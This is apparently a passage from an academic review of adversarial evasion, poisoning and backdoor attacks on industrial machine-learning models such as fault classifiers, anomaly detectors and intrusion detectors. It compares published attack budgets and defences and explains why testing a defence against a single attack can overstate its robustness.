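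Five of the evasion studies mostly use physical objects, such as stickers that confuse a camera or robot, and another five attack intrusion detectors. The remaining ten mainly cover soft sensors, predictive maintenance, and anomaly or fault detection. Kim and colleagues mention fault classification for only one of these ten, in which Yin and others showed that adversarial examples can transfer between fault detection, fault classification and soft sensing.

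The survey undercounts the field. Kim and colleagues included only open-access papers in English and searched for terms such as "industrial control systems", which a paper on fault diagnosis may not use. Neither the one-variable study nor the benchmark by Pozdnyakov and colleagues is among its 20 evasion studies, although the benchmark appeared in an open-access journal. The survey could also have missed a repeat of the one-variable experiment.

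A white-box attack by Maillard and others, described by Kim and colleagues, is close to a single-variable attack. It targets predictive-maintenance models and is designed to keep both the size of the change and the number of altered variables small. Ghosh and colleagues list an earlier l0 attack on a recurrent network that monitors the SWaT water plant. They also ran their own attack, which they call l0, but it changes 25 variables in samples recorded during an intrusion and 40 or 50 in normal ones. Their two datasets have 51 and 44 variables, so the attack changes from about half to nearly all of them.

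Research on prognostic models also covers attacks on a few sensors. *Identification of the False Data Injection Cyberattacks* reports that false data on a few sensors can severely disrupt predictions of an engine's remaining life. This finding does not show that attacking a single sensor would be enough.

The poisoning studies address a different question, because the attacker acts before or during training. Kravchik and others attacked anomaly detectors that a plant keeps retraining on recent data. They gradually moved the data from normal readings towards those of an attack, so that the retrained detector would accept the attack as normal. Tang and Xiao planted a backdoor in a network that predicts whether a power grid will stay stable after a disturbance. The backdoor made the network give the wrong answer only when a certain pattern appeared in its input. According to Kim and colleagues,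 Tang and Xiao warned that such an error could delay the disconnection of generators and lead to a blackout.

### Detectors and remaining-life models

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* (Yan, Yang and Qiu, 2021) attacks two models used in prognostics and health management (PHM), the field that predicts and diagnoses equipment failures. One is an anomaly detector for Tennessee Eastman, in which a recurrent network predicts the next set of readings from the previous 120. The detector raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the prediction.

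Yan and colleagues used a white-box attack that, like PGD, repeats small FGSM steps. It lowered the anomaly scores of faulty samples and raised those of normal ones. They measured the damage by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.88 when each scaled value could change by up to 0.00025, and to 0.62 when each could change by up to 0.035.

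The other model predicted how many more cycles a simulated aircraft engine would run. Its mean squared error rose from 243 to 421 when each scaled value could move by 0.025, and to 1,504 at 0.065. In square-root terms, the typical error was about 16 cycles at first, then 21 and 39. Yan and colleagues think the changes would go unnoticed in operation because they are almost invisible in a plot, but an automatic alarm might catch changes that are hard to see in a plot.

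*STEWART*, by Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, proposes defending predictive maintenance against white-box attacks with a stacking ensemble, in which one model learns to combine the predictions of several others.

The table compares four studies by what they let the attacker change.

| Study | Task | Models | Attack | Permitted change | Defence tested | One-variable budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
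| Zhuo and colleagues | Fault classification | Deep network, k-nearest neighbours, support vector machine | Black-box evasion | One variable | Adversarial training | Yes |
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | Fault classification | Three networks | Two black-box and four white-box evasion attacks | All 1,664 values, up to 0.3 standard deviations each | Five, plus a combination of two | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Anomaly detection | Recurrent network | White-box evasion | All values, up to 0.035 each | None | No |
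| Yan and colleagues | Remaining life | Convolutional network | White-box evasion | All values, up to 0.065 each | None | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Intrusion detection | 14 detectors | Black-box evasion | All sensors, or 25 to 50 variables | Adversarial training of two detectors | No |

The wider benchmark by Zhuo, Yin and Ge and the study of imperfect fault classifiers also belong to this literature.

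### The missing algorithms

Two of the three classifiers in the one-variable study are uncommon in this field. In the 101 studies, Kim and colleagues counted five uses of support vector machines and one of k-nearest neighbours, compared with 42 of convolutional networks and 25 of LSTM networks, a recurrent type. These counts include both models that detect attacks and models under attack. Zhuo and colleagues could not have usefully tested recurrent networks, because each of their samples covers a single moment and a recurrent network needs a sequence.

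Decision trees and methods built from them account for another 18 uses. A tree classifies a sample by applying a series of tests, such as whether variable 17 is above 0.42. If the sample's value is 0.41, a rise of 0.02 sends it down the other branch, which may end in a different label. The one-variable search needs only labels, so it would work on trees too.

The search would even be exact, because the label can change only where the variable crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Ten thresholds for a variable, for example, divide its range into 11 intervals, and the attacker has to try only one value in each. The same method works on a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, if the attacker uses the thresholds from all of them.

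Ghosh and colleagues attacked tree-based intrusion detectors by shifting all the sensor readings together. The attack reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 0% for a random forest and from 84.7% to 0% for a single decision tree. We don't know how far accuracy would have fallen if only one sensor's readings had been altered.

### The benchmark on Tennessee Eastman

Pozdnyakov and colleagues compare the widest range of attacks and defences on fault classifiers among the studies in the table. Of their three networks, the multilayer perceptron is by far the largest, with about 3.5 million parameters, compared with 205,000 for the network of gated recurrent units and 152,000 for the temporal convolutional network.

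They ran six attacks on each network, all with the same limit ε on how far any value may move:

- random noise, which adds or subtracts ε at random;
- FGSM;
- FGSM computed on a substitute network;
- PGD;
- DeepFool;
- Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The next table shows the accuracy of the undefended networks when ε is 0.3 standard deviations.

| Attack | Multilayer perceptron | Recurrent network | Convolutional network |
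|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Random noise | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| FGSM | 46% | 30% | 31% |
| FGSM on a substitute | 31% | 28% | 33% |
| PGD | 46% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24% | 22% | 19% |

Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the network, yet it roughly halved the accuracy of all three networks. Part of their weakness is therefore a general sensitivity to small errors across many readings, which has little to do with an attacker's skill.

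The choice of attack also affects how the networks compare. The perceptron looks more than three times as robust as the recurrent network under PGD, but the two are almost equal under Carlini and Wagner's attack. If Pozdnyakov and colleagues had used only PGD, they would have had good reason to recommend the perceptron.

The published results may contain a copying error. They list the same accuracy for the undefended perceptron under DeepFool and under Carlini and Wagner's attack at all 11 sizes, although the two attacks work differently and their results differ for the defended versions.

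None of the six attacks limits how many values it changes. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether an attack could succeed by changing just one of the 1,664 readings in a window, or by adding a constant offset to one of the 52 sensors.

### Explanations for the gap

The most obvious explanation is a shortage of public data. Kim and colleagues found 40 public datasets in their 101 studies, but these include everyday photographs, handwritten digits and many collections of network traffic. The two datasets that Ghosh and colleagues used, SWaT and BATADAL, are labelled only as normal or attack, so training a fault classifier on them would require further labelling. BATADAL, Tennessee Eastman and the aircraft engine data are all simulated.

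Researchers therefore return to the same few plants. Ghosh and colleagues list eight earlier evasion attacks on industrial intrusion detectors, four of which used SWaT. A lack of data can explain only this narrow choice of plants, because Pozdnyakov and colleagues had a large public dataset of labelled faults and still did not test a one-variable budget.

Borrowing from image research better explains why industrial studies usually limit how far each value may move rather than how many values may change. FGSM and PGD became standard in image research, and they suit the first kind of limit better. Yan and colleagues adapted their attack to sensor data by removing the rule that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. However, the one-pixel attack also comes from image research, so borrowing alone doesn't explain why so few industrial researchers adopted it.

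Some borrowed attacks also need more than a small adjustment. Kim and colleagues report that Kong and Ge consider FGSM unsuitable for soft sensors, which output a number instead of a label. One likely difficulty is visible in the gradient of the squared error:

∇ₓ(f(x) − y)² = 2(f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x)

If the attacker doesn't know the true value y and substitutes the model's own prediction, f(x) − y is zero and so is the gradient. Kong and Ge's attack instead pushes the prediction up. For a one-variable attack on a soft sensor, researchers would also have to decide how large an error counts as a success.

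### Realism and the one-variable budget

Physical constraints are hard to encode, and efforts to respect them tend to lead away from one-variable attacks. Ghosh and colleagues require false readings to stay within each sensor's range and to change smoothly over time. If δₜ is the list of changes at time t, they require

‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2τ

where τ sets how abruptly the changes may vary. An attacker who alters one reading by 0.5 and leaves the readings before and after it alone breaks this rule whenever 2τ is 0.5 or less. A constant offset satisfies it at every step while the offset lasts.

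Ghosh and colleagues did not model the whole plant, because of its complexity and their lack of detailed information about it. Their attack, CorrShift, relies on correlations in the data instead. It works on a batch of successive readings:

1. Set the size of the shift for each sensor at 1% of its range within the batch.
2. Pick one sensor and raise its readings.
3. Raise the sensors that correlate positively with it and lower those that correlate negatively.
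4. Query the detector and count the wrong answers.
5. Repeat with each of the other sensors as the starting point, and keep the version that causes the most errors.

This attack is almost the opposite of a single-variable attack, since it changes the reading of every sensor the attacker can reach. It reduced the accuracy of eight of the 14 detectors to below 1%.

Even so, correlation only loosely reflects how variables are physically related. CorrShift may add a constant amount to both a tank's inflow and its level, but if the inflow really increased and the outflow stayed the same, the level would keep rising.

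Other researchers enforce constraints more directly. Kim and colleagues describe an attack by Jia and others that uses a rule checker to preserve relations between readings, and one by Gunawardena and others that preserves dependencies between sensors. A rule that requires two readings to move together excludes any attack that moves only one of them. A researcher who wants realistic attacks may therefore see little reason to test single-variable attacks, even though an attacker with access to only one sensor can't make any other kind.

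Assumptions about attackers' access also help explain the limited coverage. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the plant's communication channels and knows everything about the model. Ghosh and colleagues list eight earlier attacks, five of which were tested at least partly in a white-box setting. An attacker with full control of the data stream doesn't need to stop at one variable, so a single-variable limit makes sense only in studies that assume much weaker access.

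### Missing details and the cost of a test

Ghosh and colleagues complain that many papers on industrial intrusion detectors come without code, trained models or a proper description of how the data were prepared. This particularly affects research on one-variable attacks, because a researcher who has to guess how the data were scaled can't reproduce the attack budget.

Ghosh and colleagues and Pozdnyakov and colleagues both released their code, and anyone could add a one-variable attack to either benchmark. Unreleased code therefore can't be the whole explanation.

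Cost is a more limited obstacle. With 20 possible offsets for each of the 52 sensors, a search on one of the benchmark's windows would take

20 × 52 = 1,040 queries

Trying 20 values for every reading would take 33,280 model evaluations, which is still fewer than a full one-pixel run. Large tests can take a long time with slow models, though. Ghosh and colleagues needed about 60 hours to evaluate a support vector machine on SWaT, but 34 seconds for a decision tree on the much smaller BATADAL dataset. A researcher can save time by attacking a random sample of the data.

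Of these explanations, borrowed methods and assumptions of broad access seem to best explain the missing budget, while the shortage of labelled data better explains the small number of plants. This is a judgement based on what the studies did, since none tested why researchers chose one budget over another.

### What a defence tested against one attack cannot show

An attack that finds no adversarial example may have failed because none exists or because it searched badly. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack with the same budget:

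R(best attack) ≤ the lowest accuracy under any attack tried

Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate how well a defence works. Suppose two attacks each leave 75 of 100 samples correctly labelled but fool the classifier on a different 25. An attacker who can use both leaves only 50 correctly labelled.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and a combination of two. Adversarial training used PGD samples with many values of ε. An autoencoder was meant to reconstruct clean readings from altered ones. Quantisation rounded each value to one of 32 levels. Gradient regularisation penalised a network whose output changed sharply after a small step along the gradient. Distillation trained a second network on the first network's output probabilities. The combination paired FGSM training with quantisation.

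The table shows the accuracy of the temporal convolutional network at an ε of 0.3.

| Defence | Noise | FGSM | FGSM on a substitute | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 33% | 29% | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| Adversarial training | 76% | 74% | 74% | 73% | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Autoencoder | 72% | 60% | 53% | 66% | 75% | 64% | 53% |
| Quantisation | 45% | 29% | 37% | 30% | 81% | 71% | 29% |
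| Gradient regularisation | 48% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| Distillation | 42% | 87% | 26% | 81% | 56% | 23% | 23% |
| Combination | 76% | 75% | 74% | 42% | 74% | 76% | 42% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack reduces the accuracy of a network defended by distillation to 23%, barely above the undefended network's accuracy. A researcher who tested distillation only against FGSM and PGD would report an accuracy of at least 81% and conclude that it solved the problem.

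Distillation fools FGSM and PGD by removing their gradients. During training, the scores pass through a modified softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Pozdnyakov and colleagues set the temperature T to 100. The network then has to learn scores of 400, 300 and 100 to produce the same probabilities as scores of 4, 3 and 1 would at a temperature of 1. In the usual procedure, the temperature returns to 1 after training. The second label's probability is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the computer rounds the first label's to exactly 1. This masks the gradient, but the decision boundary may be as close to the input as before. An attack computed on a substitute network avoids the masked gradient, and it left an accuracy of only 26%.

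Without the PGD column, the combination would look like the best defence in the table, with at least 74% accuracy under every other attack. It also kept 89% accuracy on unaltered data when quantisation used 256 levels, compared with 77% for adversarial training. But PGD lowers the combination's accuracy to 42%, an exception that Pozdnyakov and colleagues acknowledge for large values of ε.

PGD isn't enough as the only test either. For the recurrent network with an autoencoder, accuracy was 74% under PGD and 59% under FGSM. PGD should normally be at least as strong as FGSM, so this PGD test was probably too weak. The six attacks are all general, and an adaptive attack might outperform them.

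Protection also depends on the size of the attack used in training. Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM samples with an ε of 0.1 was not protected against attacks with an ε of 0.05 or 0.2. Training with many sizes gave broader protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 78%.

In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the effect of adversarial training on accuracy under CorrShift varied by model. It raised the accuracy of a decision tree from 0.2% to 26.3%, but lowered that of a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent, from 50.2% to 0%.

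Accuracy alone can also hide how a detector failed. Ghosh and colleagues count a support vector machine among the detectors that kept some robustness, because its accuracy under CorrShift was 12.1%. But about 12% of the samples were real intrusions, and the detector caught all of them with a precision of 12.1%. This means it flagged essentially every sample, which makes it useless to an operator.

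Results from one attack budget may not carry over to another. Quantisation, for example, rounds away small changes. If a variable spans six standard deviations, 32 levels lie about 0.19 standard deviations apart, so a shift of 0.05 leaves roughly three quarters of values at the same level. A one-variable attack that moves a reading by a tenth of its range crosses about three levels. Quantisation would therefore probably do little against such an attack, even where it helps against small changes to every value.

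The search by Zhuo and colleagues is limited mainly by its scope. It tests changes to one variable fairly thoroughly, but it can't show how their defended network would respond to small changes in all 52 variables, or to changes in two. Testing pairs would be feasible on a few hundred samples. With ten values for each variable, the 1,326 pairs would take 132,600 queries per sample.
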